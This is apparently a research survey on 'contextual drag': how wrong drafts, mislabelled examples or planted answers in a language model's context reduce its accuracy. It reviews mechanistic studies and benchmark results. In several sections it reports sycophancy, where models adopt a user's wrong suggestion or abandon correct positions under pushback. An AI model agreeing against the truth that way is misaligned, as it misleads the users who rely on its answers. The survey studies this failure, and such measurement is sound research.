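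When the researchers gave GPT-J wrong examples, removing all the layers after layer 16 raised its accuracy from 37.4% to 47.7%. Removing only the attention heads in those layers raised it to 47.6%, while removing only the feed-forward networks raised it to 38.0%. This is direct evidence that attention can carry errors forward from the context. The evidence is much weaker for other models. In GPT-NeoX, the largest, removing the late layers raised accuracy by less than a percentage point, and removing only their attention heads didn't raise it at all.

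The researchers then looked for individual "false induction heads", which attend to the wrong labels of similar examples and make those labels more likely. They scored each head by its attention weights *A*(*x*, *y<sub>i</sub>*) from a new input *x* to the label *y<sub>i</sub>* of each example:

$$\mathrm{PM} = \sum_{i\,\in\,\text{same class}} A(x,y_i)\;-\;\frac{1}{m-1}\sum_{i\,\in\,\text{other classes}} A(x,y_i)$$

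where *m* is the number of possible labels. If the new input is "beet", a head scores highly when it attends to the labels after "tomato", "garlic" and "kale" and ignores the rest.

Halawi and colleagues zeroed the five highest-scoring heads in GPT-J, about 1% of the total, and closed an average of 38.9% of the gap between the model's accuracy with correct examples and its accuracy with wrong ones. Accuracy with correct examples fell only slightly, and zeroing five random heads barely helped. They had chosen the heads using only the toy task, so the same heads seem to copy wrong labels across quite different subjects.

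However, more than 60% of the gap remained. Other components may also copy the labels, self-repair may hide part of the effect, or setting the heads to zero may have disrupted the model in other ways. On a hate-speech dataset where half the labels were wrong, the ablation slightly widened the gap instead.

The model also may not have been making a mistake, because someone who labels 40 texts in the same odd way may want the next one labelled that way too. But a user who pastes in a failed solution and asks for a better one clearly doesn't want the failure repeated. Halawi and colleagues didn't test whether telling a model that the labels were wrong would change what these heads do, which is the most important question for contextual drag.

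### Distraction by any token in the context

Induction heads copy only when the current text matches something earlier. In *Llama See, Llama Do*, Niu, Yuan and colleagues (2025) found that a word's presence in the prompt can make a model more likely to output it even without such a match. Llama-3.1-8B confidently completes "Greece is located on the continent of" with "Europe". If the prompt first states that Iraq is in Asia, "Asia" becomes the most likely answer. Putting just the word "Asia" before the question also raises its probability.

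Contextual entrainment is a model's tendency to give a higher probability to any token that has appeared in its context, including one picked at random. In GPT-2 XL and four Llama models, distracting tokens with initial probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 1,000 became 10 to 100 times as likely after appearing in the context.

The effect was stronger when the context was false. "Japan is in Africa" was more distracting than "Japan is in Asia" when the question was about Greece. A wrong draft also contains false statements, so entrainment might boost its numbers especially strongly, though Niu and colleagues tested only simple facts. Entrainment could help explain why a wrong answer such as $95.04 reappears at the end of a new solution whose other lines differ from the draft's.

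To find the heads behind the effect, the researchers attached a learnable on/off switch to each of the 1,024 heads in Llama-3.1-8B. They trained the switches to widen the gap between the logits of the correct and distracting tokens while turning off as few heads as possible. The method selected 30 to 110 heads, depending on the type of fact.

For questions about capital cities, it selected 36 heads. On test questions that hadn't been used to choose the heads, a distracting statement moved the distracting token from an average rank of about 1,757th among possible next tokens to 38th. With the 36 heads turned off, the same statement moved it only to about 1,290th. Turning them off lowered the model's scores on tests such as translation and spelling correction by at most about 3%, so the model could still learn from examples in its context. This suggests that harmful copying can be at least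 partly separated from useful copying.

Two details weaken the result. The correct capital had an average rank of 1 in every condition, so in this test the heads mainly affected how far ahead the right answer was. The selected heads also varied with the type of fact, with only some overlap. A developer who wanted to prevent distraction would probably need to switch off a different set of heads for each kind of question, and nobody would know which set to use for a new mathematics problem.

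### Competition between right and wrong steps

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Reasoning Hop Exposes Weaknesses*, studied errors in multi-step reasoning. They gave four open models tasks that require using the same skill many times, such as multiplying long numbers or tracking a state through 50 actions. Most errors were of a few types. On the 50-action task, 78.6% of errors came from recalling the wrong name.

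The researchers compared what happened inside the models just before correct and wrong tokens, and described two groups of heads:

- Answer-writing heads, mainly in the later layers, put information about the next token into the running total. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, 6 of the 10 most important were the same for correct and wrong predictions.
- Processing heads, mostly in earlier layers, prepare that information. Apart from a few basic heads that every prediction needed, those behind correct and wrong predictions were almost entirely different.

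When the model was about to make an error, the answer-writing heads carried both the right and the wrong token. In the two heads that the researchers examined, the wrong token had an average rank of 2.5 and the right one 4.3. Switching off any one of four processing heads raised the average probability of the right token by about 0.6. After this correction, the model relied on nearly the same processing heads as when it was right without intervention. It had therefore been computing the correct step even when it was about to make an error, but other heads had overridden it.

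Li and colleagues turned this into a method for correcting errors as the model writes. When the model is unusually uncertain about a token, a small second model selects heads to switch off. Across seven tasks, the average accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct rose from 41.7% to 48.5%. When the researchers supplied the exact positions of the errors, accuracy reached 61.3%. Qwen3-8B, which already scored 80.5%, gained only 1.6 points from the automatic version. At least for the weaker model, much of the difficulty seems to be knowing when to intervene.

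If a wrong draft works in a similar way, a model may still compute the right step while the draft makes a wrong one more likely. That would be consistent with models recognising an error and then repeating it. But Li and colleagues studied errors on long problems without planting a draft, and didn't compare the same step with and without a bad example in the context. They suggest that the heads that make wrong tokens more likely follow local patterns, which the heads could do without copying an earlier mistake.

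### What could carry a method

Copying tokens can't explain how a model reuses a draft's method in a new attempt without repeating its lines. To do that, the model would need to represent the method separately from the draft's words and numbers.

Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, found that models can do this for simple tasks. They gave a model pairs of words related in some way, such as opposites, and recorded the average output of each head. They then shuffled the second words so that the pairs no longer showed the relation, and patched in the recorded outputs one head at a time. A few heads restored much of the ability to answer. Adding up their average outputs gives the function vector for task *t*:

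$$v_t = \sum_{a\in\mathcal{A}} \bar a^{\,t}$$

where 𝒜 is the set of the most influential heads, ten in the case of GPT-J, and *ā<sup>t</sup>* is a head's average output on that task.

The researchers added this vector to the model's running total while it read a prompt with no examples. Across six tasks, including opposites, capitals and translation into French, accuracy rose from 5.5% to 57.5% in GPT-J and from 8.2% to 83.8% in Llama 2 with 70 billion parameters. The vector for opposites also worked in ordinary sentences. GPT-J completed "When I think of the word…, it usually means" with the opposite 68% of the time with the vector and almost never without it.

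A vector that meant roughly "add the percentages back to the sale price" could carry the coat draft's mistake over to another calculation. But Todd and colleagues tested relatively simple tasks, many of which had one-word answers. *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models* (2025) found that function vectors tend to work only at certain key tokens, such as the colon before an answer. A multi-step method probably needs a representation that lasts longer, or one that the model rebuilds at each step.

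Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, traced a simple pattern from one set of words to another. Llama3-70B saw two sequences such as "pen cup pen" and "fox sun fox", followed by "jar leaf", and had to answer "jar". It succeeded 95% of the time on arbitrary tokens, so it couldn't rely on knowing which words usually go together. Three groups of heads carried out the task in order:

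1. Heads in early layers replaced each word with its role, turning "pen cup pen" into something like ABA.
2. Heads in middle layers predicted the next role from the earlier sequences. Here they predicted A.
3. Heads in later layers looked up which word had that role in the current sequence, which was "jar".

Patching experiments support this account. The researchers built pairs of prompts in which the same word played different roles. Copying the outputs of the relevant heads from one prompt into the other shifted the model towards the answer that fitted the pattern in the first prompt. Ablating any of the three groups of heads quickly reduced the probability of the right answer to zero. The heads that predicted roles were mostly different from ordinary induction heads (the scores had a correlation of 0.13), but closely matched the heads behind function vectors (0.82).

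Here the model reused a structure without the words, but the structure had only three slots. The heads also kept some information about the actual words, so the roles weren't perfectly abstract. A model may therefore not fully separate the method in a wrong draft from its wording.

The same kind of pattern copying doesn't seem to depend on attention. Li and Webb (2026), in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, trained small networks on a similar task. They altered each network's internal representation of the example to stand for the opposite pattern, and counted how often the answer flipped. In ordinary transformers, the answer flipped 100% of the time when the training data used 10,000 different tokens, but never when it used 50 (at least when they first learned the task). Transformers with modified attention mostly gave similar results, and the same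 signs of abstract processing appeared in plain multilayer perceptrons, which have no attention.

So data diversity mattered more than architecture in these experiments. This is evidence that attention is not the specific cause of structural reuse, although transformers use attention to carry it out. The networks were small and the sequences only a few tokens long, so the finding may not extend to whole solutions.

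### Copying the meaning when copying the words fails

Other experiments show that a model can reuse content even after losing the ability to copy it exactly. In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) distinguished ordinary "token" induction heads from "concept" induction heads, which copy the meaning of a whole word. They found the concept heads by looking for heads that raise the probability of the token after next. For example, "waxwing" consists of the tokens "w", "ax" and "wing". A head that raises the probability of "ax" before the model has written "w" is probably carrying the whole word.

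The researchers ablated token induction heads and concept induction heads separately in four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. Without token induction heads, Llama-2-7b couldn't copy nonsense but could still translate words from a list. Without concept induction heads, it got worse at translation, synonyms and opposites but could still copy exactly. Llama-3-8b and OLMo-2-7b gave similar results, but the results for Pythia-6.9b were less clear.

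In the most relevant examples, models had to copy a passage after losing 32 token induction heads. Llama-2-7b paraphrased a sentence, changing some words and their order but keeping its meaning. Llama-3-8b, asked to copy a short Python loop that collected every second item in a list, rewrote it as a list comprehension, a more compact way to do the same thing.

If this also happens with wrong solutions, blocking exact copying would leave much of the problem unsolved, because a model could rewrite a faulty loop and keep the same bug. But these are individual examples in which the model was trying to copy, so they don't show that it would reuse the method when asked for a new solution.

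### The gap in reasoning models

No published study appears to have located the cause of structural reuse inside a reasoning model. Cheng and colleagues infer the reuse from the models' outputs, using tree edit distance to measure structural similarity. Experiments on the internals of reasoning models have so far addressed other questions.

*Thought Anchors* (2025) identified "receiver heads", which concentrate their attention on particular earlier sentences in a chain of thought. Ablating them reduced accuracy more than ablating random heads. Reasoning models evidently use certain earlier steps, but the drop in accuracy suggests that these steps were mostly helpful. The experiment didn't test whether the same heads also lead a model back to a wrong approach it had abandoned. The patching experiments in *An Enigma of Artificial Reason* (2026) are more relevant to errors because they changed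 a model's verdict on whether a solution was valid, but they don't show that patching can make a model produce a new solution.

Ablations in reasoning models can also be hard to interpret. Park, Jeong and Kang (2025), in *Thinking Sparks!*, switched off small groups of heads that had become active during reasoning training. In a model with 1.5 billion parameters, the score on AIME 2024 fell from 30.0% to 26.6%. In a related model with 7 billion parameters, the score rose from 40.0% to 53.3%. AIME has 30 problems a year, so the smaller model lost about one problem and the larger one gained about four.

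Dura, Öztürk and Tekir (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Sequential Activation Patching*, tried to trace effects across a whole chain of thought. They prompted Qwen2.5-0.5B, an ordinary model, to reason step by step through short arithmetic problems. They then copied attention head outputs from these runs into runs where the model answered directly, inserting them just after the words "The answer is". This moved the direct answers towards those the model gave when it reasoned. Outputs from a different problem had a weaker but noticeable effect, and random ones did not reproduce it, so the heads seem to carry something more general than the numbers in one problem.

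Ablating these heads also disrupted what Dura and colleagues call exemplar–target separation, which suggests that some of the heads help the model keep a worked example separate from the problem it has to solve. A failure to separate them could plausibly contribute to contextual drag, but the worked examples in this experiment were correct, so it did not test the effect of flawed ones.

A direct test would give a reasoning model the same problem twice, each time with a wrong draft that uses a different method. Researchers would patch activations from one run into the other and check whether the new solution switched methods. *Localizing Circuits for Deductive Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models* (2026) uses path patching to measure how one head affects another, and the same technique could then help trace how information from the draft reaches the new attempt.

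This would be much harder than the experiments with labels and capitals, where the outcome is a single token at a known position. A method takes hundreds of tokens to write out, and the tokens of two solutions no longer line up once their wording differs. The choice of method may also depend on many heads at once. Even in their model of half a billion parameters, Dura and colleagues found that patching one head at a time had no meaningful effect.

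## Experiments that put a wrong solution in the context

Behavioural experiments compare only what a model writes with and without a wrong solution in its context, so they don't need to trace a method through the network.

Researchers ran experiments of this kind before the term "contextual drag" existed. Earlier experiments often used "noisy rationales", worked examples whose steps are partly irrelevant or wrong. Cheng and colleagues cite work by Zhou, Tao and colleagues (2024), Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) and Lee, Jo and colleagues (2026) as evidence that such material can substantially lower a model's performance, even when the prompt tells the model to criticise it. They also cite Zhou's work as a sign that step-by-step reasoning can help a model filter out the noise. These studies did not settle how reasoning models would respond to a complete wrong attempt at the same problem they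 had to solve.

### Choosing the problems and the drafts

Cheng and colleagues tested 11 reasoning models. Three were proprietary: OpenAI's GPT-5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro. The other eight were open-weight models, which anyone can download, with 7 to 120 billion parameters. There were eight tests:

- AIME 2024 and 2025, and the same two years of HMMT, another high-school mathematics competition
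- GPQA Diamond, a set of hard multiple-choice science questions, and MMLU-Redux, which covers many subjects
- CRUXEval-I, in which the model has to find an input that makes a short program return a given output
- the Game of 24, in which the player combines four numbers into an expression equal to 24.

The proprietary models took only the mathematics tests, because running them on everything would have cost too much.

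For each test, the researchers first ran the open-weight models without any drafts. The three best became the "anchor models" for that test, and their wrong answers became the drafts, so the drafts were realistic attempts by capable models. The researchers then kept only the problems on which the anchor models had given at least two correct and two wrong answers. That left 10 of the 30 problems in AIME 2024, 13 in AIME 2025, 16 in HMMT 2024 and 21 in HMMT 2025. The other sets ranged from 132 questions in GPQA Diamond to 653 in the Game of 24.

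Each model attempted these problems with no draft in the context, with one wrong draft, and with two. The drafts contained only the written solution, without the long chain of thought behind it. When there was a draft, the researchers prompted the model to check it step by step, stop at the first fatal error, and give a verdict of "Correct" or "Incorrect". The model then had to write a complete solution, for which it could "reuse sound ideas from the draft". The researchers sampled 16 answers per question in each condition.

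### What a wrong draft costs

One wrong draft cost most of the open-weight models roughly 10 to 20 percentage points on the mathematics tests, and often more on the others. These rows show how much the results varied (accuracy in %):

| Model | Test | Clean slate | One wrong draft | Two wrong drafts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | AIME 2024 | 51.9 | 17.5 | 21.3 |
| Nemotron-32B | AIME 2024 | 83.8 | 67.5 | 63.1 |
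| Gemini 3 Pro | AIME 2024 | 98.8 | 98.8 | 95.0 |
| GPT-5 | HMMT 2025 | 91.1 | 84.8 | 85.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | HMMT 2024 | 21.9 | 22.3 | 27.0 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | CRUXEval-I | 89.2 | 81.0 | 77.9 |
| Nemotron-32B | MMLU-Redux | 67.3 | 32.7 | 20.1 |
| Qwen3-32B | Game of 24 | 78.5 | 43.4 | 25.5 |

With one wrong draft in its context, GPT-OSS-20B had the largest performance drop of any model on AIME 2024. It was never an anchor model, so every draft it saw came from another model. Its losses can't come only from seeing the mistakes it usually makes.

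Larger models weren't reliably less affected by a wrong draft. On AIME 2024, a wrong draft lowered Qwen3-8B's score by 25 points and Qwen3-32B's by 24. In Nvidia's Nemotron family, the 7-billion-parameter model lost 14 points and the 32-billion one lost 16. GPT-OSS was an exception, with the 120-billion-parameter model losing 23 points and the 20-billion one losing 34.

On HMMT 2024, some models did slightly better with wrong drafts. Qwen3-8B's score rose from 21.9% to 27.0% with two wrong drafts, and a small model based on Llama rose from 5.1% to 9.8%. The drafts they were given came from much stronger models, so even a failed attempt may have contained steps that the weaker models couldn't find alone. This would fit the theoretical result that added text can help when the model starts far from the right answer.

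Gemini 3 Pro's results barely changed, which is encouraging but hard to interpret. The problems were selected because they were difficult for the open-weight anchor models, and Gemini 3 Pro solved nearly all of them when it had no wrong solution in its context. A fairer test would use problems that Gemini 3 Pro gets right only some of the time. The two Gemini models also have identical reported scores on AIME 2025 in all three conditions. This may be a coincidence, but it is a reason to treat the lack of change with some caution.

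Giving a model more attempts helped some models much more than others. Cheng and colleagues also measured how often at least one of five attempts was correct. For GPT-OSS-20B on AIME 2024, a wrong draft reduced this rate from 83% to 40%, leaving the model almost unable to solve many of the problems. For Nemotron-32B, the rate fell only from 100% to 94%, because the draft made correct solutions less frequent but rarely eliminated them.

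### Correct drafts and mixtures

Prompts with a correct draft have the same format as prompts with a wrong one, so they partly test whether the longer prompt alone lowers accuracy. On AIME 2024, GPT-OSS-20B scored 73.1% with one correct draft, 51.9% with no draft, and 17.5% with a wrong draft. The format alone therefore can't explain the difference between the scores with correct and wrong drafts.

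The model still failed more than a quarter of the time with a correct solution in its context, so it also wasn't simply copying whatever answer it saw. The correct draft multiplied the odds of a correct answer by about 2.5, while the wrong draft divided them by about 5. The same imbalance appears in the other three mathematics tests. This may be because the format itself lowers scores, which would reduce the benefit of a correct draft and add to the harm of a wrong one. In fact, when the prompt no longer asked for a check of the draft, GPT-OSS-20B's score with a wrong draft rose from 17.5% to 41.3%.

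Cheng and colleagues then put one to four drafts in the context, in every combination of correct and wrong. Correct drafts generally raised accuracy greatly. When all the drafts were wrong, accuracy dropped sharply, and it tended to drop further with more drafts. Mixtures could still lower accuracy when most of the drafts were wrong, notably for GPT-OSS-120B and Nemotron-32B on CRUXEval-I and GPQA Diamond. A system that collects several solutions and asks a model to merge them may therefore do worst on hard problems, where most of the solutions are wrong.

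Additional wrong drafts lowered accuracy less consistently on the mathematics tests. A second one lowered GPT-OSS-120B's accuracy on AIME 2025 from 55% to 40% but raised Nemotron-7B's on AIME 2024 from 53% to 59%. On MMLU-Redux, which is multiple-choice, a second wrong draft lowered accuracy for all eight open-weight models. Two wrong drafts are probably more likely to agree when there are few possible answers, and agreement may make them more persuasive.

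### Measuring how close a solution stays to the draft

Lower accuracy doesn't show that a model reused the draft's reasoning, because the draft could have confused it in some other way. To test for reuse, Cheng and colleagues used the Game of 24, where each solution is a single expression that they could write as a tree. The numbers are the leaves, and each operation is a node joining the two parts it combines. The tree edit distance between two expressions is the smallest number of node insertions, deletions and relabellings needed to turn one tree into the other.

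Take the numbers 2, 3, 4 and 12. A wrong draft proposes (12 ÷ 3 + 4) × 2, which equals 16. One correct solution is (12 ÷ 3 + 2) × 4. It has the same tree with the 2 and the 4 exchanged, so its distance from the draft is two relabellings. Another correct solution is (12 × 2) × (4 − 3), which takes five edits:

1. Delete the "+", so that 12 ÷ 3, 4 and 2 all hang directly from the top "×".
2. Insert a "−" that joins the 4 and the 2.
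3. Relabel the "÷" as "×".
4. Relabel the 3 as 2.
5. Relabel the 2 under the "−" as 3.

Without the draft, a model could find either solution. If it finds the one closer to the draft more often after seeing it, the draft has probably influenced its search, even though the answer is correct.

For each problem, the researchers measured the distance from the draft to the clean-slate answers, and from the draft to the answers that the model wrote after seeing it. The latter were significantly closer to the draft across the models. With two drafts, *d*<sub>1</sub> and *d*<sub>2</sub>, they used the distance from an answer *g* to the nearer one:

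$$\mathrm{TED}'(g,\{d_1,d_2\})=\min\big(\mathrm{TED}(g,d_1),\,\mathrm{TED}(g,d_2)\big)$$

Taking a minimum lowers every distance, including those for clean-slate answers, so the comparison remains fair. Answers written after the drafts were again closer.

The prompt had invited the models to reuse sound ideas, which might have caused the gap. The researchers therefore repeated the experiment without that invitation, and the gap remained.

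The result is good evidence that the draft influences the new solution, but weaker evidence about how. In the Game of 24 the answer is the expression, so the measure can't separate reuse of the answer from reuse of the structure. The researchers also compared average distances, which can fall because most answers move slightly towards the draft or because a few copy it exactly. The clean-slate answers were also correct more often, and correct expressions may tend to be further from a wrong draft than other wrong expressions. If so, the lower accuracy with the draft would produce part of the gap. Comparing correct answers only with correct answers, and wrong with wrong, would help to rule this out. The gap generally persisted among answers in which the model had first correctly rejected the draft, which is evidence against this explanation.

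### When staying close is harmless

Cheng and colleagues stress that tree edit distance doesn't measure performance. Editing a draft can be a good strategy when most of it is right, and *Divergent-Convergent Reasoning* (2026) gives an example with GPT-OSS-120B. The problem, from AIME 2024, asks how many ways black and white chips can be arranged on a 5 × 5 grid under certain rules. All four initial attempts were wrong. Two gave 1,024, which is 2<sup>10</sup>, as if each of the ten rows and columns could have either colour. After reading these attempts, two of four reviewers, all run on the same model, noticed that the rules exclude 122 of those cases, which gives the correct answer, 902. The other two reviewers agreed in the next round.

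This solution kept most of the wrong argument and added the missing constraint. It shows that a model can recover even when every attempt in its context is wrong, though a single example can't show how often this happens.

Experiments with programs provide broader evidence that the same increase in similarity to a failed attempt can do different amounts of harm. *Try Again, Don't Look Back* (2026) compares small code models that saw their failed program with models that tried again without seeing it. On a scale from 0 to 1, consecutive programs were 0.30 to 0.38 more similar when the model saw the failed one. The share of nearly identical retries rose from 2–14% to 33–68%. The increase in similarity was about the same at every model size, up to 7 billion parameters, but it harmed the larger models less because their failed programs were better starting points.

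### Answers planted in a conversation

Nam and colleagues showed that a wrong answer can considerably impair a model's performance even without the reasoning that a full draft contains. They tested GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Pro and seven open-weight models with 2 to 9 billion parameters. In one condition, the user adds a suggestion to the question, such as "I think the correct answer is 12". In another, the assistant has already given a wrong answer one or more times, and the user repeats the question after each. Nobody tells the model that the answer is wrong.

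For mathematics and code, the planted error was usually the model's own most common mistake. For multiple-choice questions, it was a randomly chosen wrong option. The mathematics test consisted of 43 problems about shapes in space, with 50 answers sampled for each (accuracy in %):

| Model | No planted answer | User suggests a wrong answer | Assistant gave it twice before |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 45.6 | 17.9 | 16.6 |
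| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 84.6 | 68.6 | 79.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64.9 | 41.3 | 38.1 |

Nam and colleagues report that models lost an average of 39% of their original accuracy when the wrong solution came as a user suggestion, and 37% when it came as an earlier assistant answer. In percentage points, the average losses were about 22 and 20.

On coding problems, a wrong program reduced accuracy by 45% when it came from the user and by 36% when it appeared in five earlier assistant turns. These are presumably relative reductions too. Each model was tested on 50 problems it had failed on its first try, which resembles a user pasting in broken code. A model that always fails a problem can't do worse on it, so the reductions must come from problems the model sometimes solves. The 50 problems also differed between models, so the scores don't show which model is the most robust.

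The models' mistakes tended to repeat the planted answer, whereas distraction alone should have spread their new mistakes over all the wrong options. GPQA Diamond has three wrong options per question, so about a third of an unaffected model's mistakes would match a randomly chosen one. After two earlier turns with the same wrong answer, 45% to 87% of the models' mistakes repeated it. After ten turns, 75% to 99% did.

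User suggestions had a much less consistent effect, with 35% to 89% of mistakes matching the planted option. The lowest figure, for a Gemma model with 2 billion parameters, is about what chance would produce. The highest was for Qwen2.5-3B, whose accuracy fell from 29% to 7%, well below the 25% expected from random guessing.

Repeating the wrong answer more times generally lowered accuracy further. Across six multiple-choice tests, Qwen2.5-3B's average accuracy fell from 58% with no planted answer to 48% after one turn with a wrong answer and 38% after five. However, an assistant rarely gives the same answer ten times in a conversation, and a model may treat the repetition as a pattern to continue. The results for one or two turns are probably more relevant to ordinary use.

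### Does it matter whose mistake it is?

A model might follow a user's suggestion out of sycophancy, a tendency to agree with the user at the expense of the truth. It might repeat an earlier assistant answer to stay consistent. The results in mathematics don't consistently favour either explanation. Claude Sonnet 4.6 lost 16 points after a user's suggestion but only 5 after its supposed earlier answers, while the other two models lost slightly more after their supposed earlier answers.

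On controversial claims, the order was reversed for Claude. Nam and colleagues asked the three proprietary models to answer yes or no to 56 claims, such as whether employers should be allowed to track their staff. The models went against their usual position less than 5% of the time. This rose to an average of 18% when the user supported the opposite position and 28% when the assistant appeared to have taken it earlier. For Claude, the figures were 25% and 40%.

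*Position Matters More Than Channel* (2026) compared two ways of putting a full solution in the context, as the model's own turn and as a quote from another participant, and detected no difference between them. This fits the earlier point that the marks showing who wrote each turn are just more tokens. It also suggests that sycophancy isn't needed to explain a draft's influence, though it may add to it.

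### Fewer different answers

Planted answers also made the models less varied. Nam and colleagues measured this with entropy. If a model chooses option *i* in a proportion *p<sub>i</sub>* of its answers, the entropy in bits is

$$H=-\sum_i p_i\log_2 p_i$$

Entropy is 2 when four options are equally common, 1 when the answers are split evenly between two of them, and 0 when every answer is the same. On 50 questions from GPQA Diamond, the average entropy of Gemma-2-9B's answers was 0.86 without a planted answer, 0.46 after two turns with a wrong planted answer, and 0 after ten. The answers became similarly uniform when the planted answers were correct, with entropy falling to 0.50 after two turns and 0.01 after ten.

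The same thing happened with programs. For five coding problems, the researchers rewrote a working solution to use a different method, presented it as correct, and sampled 50 new programs from each model. After five turns showing the rewritten solution, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote exactly the same program all 50 times on three of the five problems. Without those turns, it had written 13, 3 and 27 different programs for the three problems.

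Counting identical programs is a poor way to tell whether a model adopts a method, so the researchers also checked for the method itself. In one problem, the usual solution fills in a table step by step, while the rewritten one uses recursion, in which a function calls itself. None of GPT-4.1's 50 clean-slate programs used recursion this way. After it saw the rewritten solution, all 50 of its programs did, whether the solution came from the user or from earlier assistant turns.

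The recursive solution, as printed in the paper, also has a bug in which the function calls itself by the wrong name. In the sample outputs, both GPT-4.1 and Claude used the right name but kept the recursion, so they evidently fixed the error while reusing the method. This is the clearest example in these experiments of a model reusing a structure without copying the text, although the structure here was sound.

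### Would unrelated text do the same?

A prompt that includes a wrong draft is longer than one without it, has different instructions, and contains an answer that the model could copy. *Selection, Recombination, or a Fresh Solve?* (2026) separates the effects of some of these differences. In its experiment, a model reads several candidate solutions to a competition problem and produces one answer. When all the candidates were wrong, the model was less accurate than when it solved the problem from scratch.

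On AIME problems, 84.5% of the model's wrong answers matched a candidate solution's answer when the model had seen the candidates. When it hadn't seen them, 37.1% still matched, because some mistakes are common. The large difference suggests that the candidates influenced the model, but an experiment that counts matches without this baseline will exaggerate their influence.

The experiment also replaced the candidates with pieces of solutions to other problems, matched for length. This lowered accuracy to 16 percentage points below a fresh solve. Accuracy was about 4.5 points higher with wrong solutions to the right problem than with these unrelated ones, but the difference was small enough to be chance. Of the 192 wrong answers in the unrelated condition, 104 matched an answer to one of the other problems. The instruction to combine candidates may have encouraged the model to give one of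 the answers in its context.

Cheng and colleagues' experiment had no unrelated drafts, which makes its accuracy losses hard to interpret. The results with correct drafts show that content matters, but not how much accuracy a model would lose with an unrelated draft of the same length. The structural result is less affected, because a longer prompt wouldn't by itself move an expression closer to a particular draft.

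Other evidence suggests that unrelated text isn't always so harmful. *Position Matters More Than Channel* used borderline questions that the model had first answered correctly. When asked again, the model failed on 5.2% of them with nothing else in the context, 6.9% after a filler paragraph, and 18.0% after a worked solution for a wrong option. This suggests that content mattered more than extra text in this set-up. *The Illusion of Robustness* (2026) reports that task-irrelevant text changed the average accuracy of GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 by at most about 2 percentage points, though individual answers could still change from right to wrong or from wrong to right. The experiments by Nam and colleagues also suggest that content matters more than added length, since a one-sentence suggestion hardly lengthens the prompt.

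The results of such experiments can also depend on whether the context states a final answer. *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026) examines experiments that corrupt part of a chain of thought to find out which steps a model relies on. Models with 3 to 32 billion parameters tended to follow the stated final answer instead of working it out again from the steps. Deleting only the line that stated the answer made a 3-billion-parameter model nearly 20 times less sensitive to corruption at the end of the chain.

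The drafts in Cheng and colleagues' experiment were complete solutions, so they normally included final answers. Some of the lost accuracy may therefore come from the answer rather than the reasoning. Removing the final answer from each wrong draft would test this, as would giving the model only the wrong answer. If the drafts without answers lowered accuracy just as much, that would be much stronger evidence that the model reuses flawed reasoning.

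### How far the numbers apply

On AIME 2024, each of the ten problems accounts for ten percentage points. The reported margin of error for GPT-OSS-20B's clean-slate score is 1.5 points, which is far too narrow to include the uncertainty from using so few problems. Sixteen answers per problem give a better estimate of how the model does on those ten, but they are little help in predicting how it would do on others. The consistent results across eight tests, some with hundreds of questions, are more convincing than any single mathematics score.

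The selection of problems also makes the average loss larger than it would be in ordinary use. Cheng and colleagues deliberately chose problems that a model sometimes solves and sometimes fails, because a draft can change the outcome most on these. If the 20 AIME 2024 problems they left out were unaffected, GPT-OSS-20B's loss of 34 points would be about 11 points on the whole test. The selected problems are still the right ones to study when deciding whether to show a model its failed attempts, since a second attempt is unnecessary on problems the model always solves.

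A wrong answer in the context may also affect problems that a model finds easy. Nam and colleagues compared each model's accuracy on a problem before and after they planted a wrong answer. For GPT-4.1 the two were almost unrelated, with correlations of 0.13 and 0.22, so it often failed on problems that it had solved reliably. They conclude that initial competence offers little protection. This is too strong for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose correlations ranged from 0.52 to 0.74, so the problems they had found easy mostly remained the easier ones.

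### Models released later in 2026

GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro are no longer the strongest models, and no published study appears to have repeated the experiment with wrong drafts on their successors. Related tests suggest that newer models vary widely.

*When Context Misleads* (2026) uses misleading worked examples instead of a failed attempt at the same problem. It reports a "Reality Rate", which appears to be the share of answers that follow the facts, out of those that follow either the facts or the misleading context. GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest rate of the frontier models tested, at 55%, followed by Kimi K3 at 45%, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash at 37% and Gemini 3.5 Flash at 14%. As with the mislabelled vegetables, though, a model may follow the examples because it infers that the user wants it to.

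*TrussTutor-Bench* (2026) tests whether models stand by correct work. A student presents a correct solution to an engineering problem about forces in structures, then insists that it is wrong. Accuracy ranged from 46.5% for GLM-5.3-Flash to 98.5% for Gemini 4 Argon, a spread of 52 points, compared with 32.5 points when the student didn't push back. A model's ability to solve the problems was only loosely related to how well it resisted the student's claim. At least one recent model can thus resist a false claim in its context almost completely. But rejecting a claim is easier than writing a new solution without being influenced by an old one, so even Gemini 4 Argon might show contextual drag.

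## Models that continue after their own mistakes

Models make most of their mistakes on problems they find hard, so one error will often follow another even if the first doesn't influence the second. Suppose a model gets 95% of steps right on easy tasks and 60% on hard ones, and half of its tasks are hard. It will go wrong on 36% of the steps that follow an error, but on only 19% of those after a correct step. To find out whether errors cause further errors, researchers have to change the history while keeping the task the same.

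### Adding up numbers for a hundred turns

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) did this with a task that requires no planning or outside knowledge. The prompt contains a dictionary that maps five-letter words to numbers between −99 and 99. In each turn the user names a word, and the model looks up its number, adds it to a running total and writes the new total. If the total is 40 and the word is worth −12, the new total is 28.

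They tested models with 4 to 32 billion parameters from the Qwen3 and Gemma3 families. All but the two smallest got the first turn right almost every time. If a model's accuracy per turn stayed constant at *p*, its chance of a perfect record would fall to one half after

$$H_{0.5} = \frac{\ln 0.5}{\ln p}$$

turns, which is 69 turns for an accuracy of 99%. The best model, Qwen3-32B, fell below one half within 15 turns. Its accuracy on individual turns declined as the conversation went on. Sinha and colleagues scored only the change from one total to the next, so a model that added correctly to a wrong total still got credit. Old errors carried forward therefore can't explain the decline.

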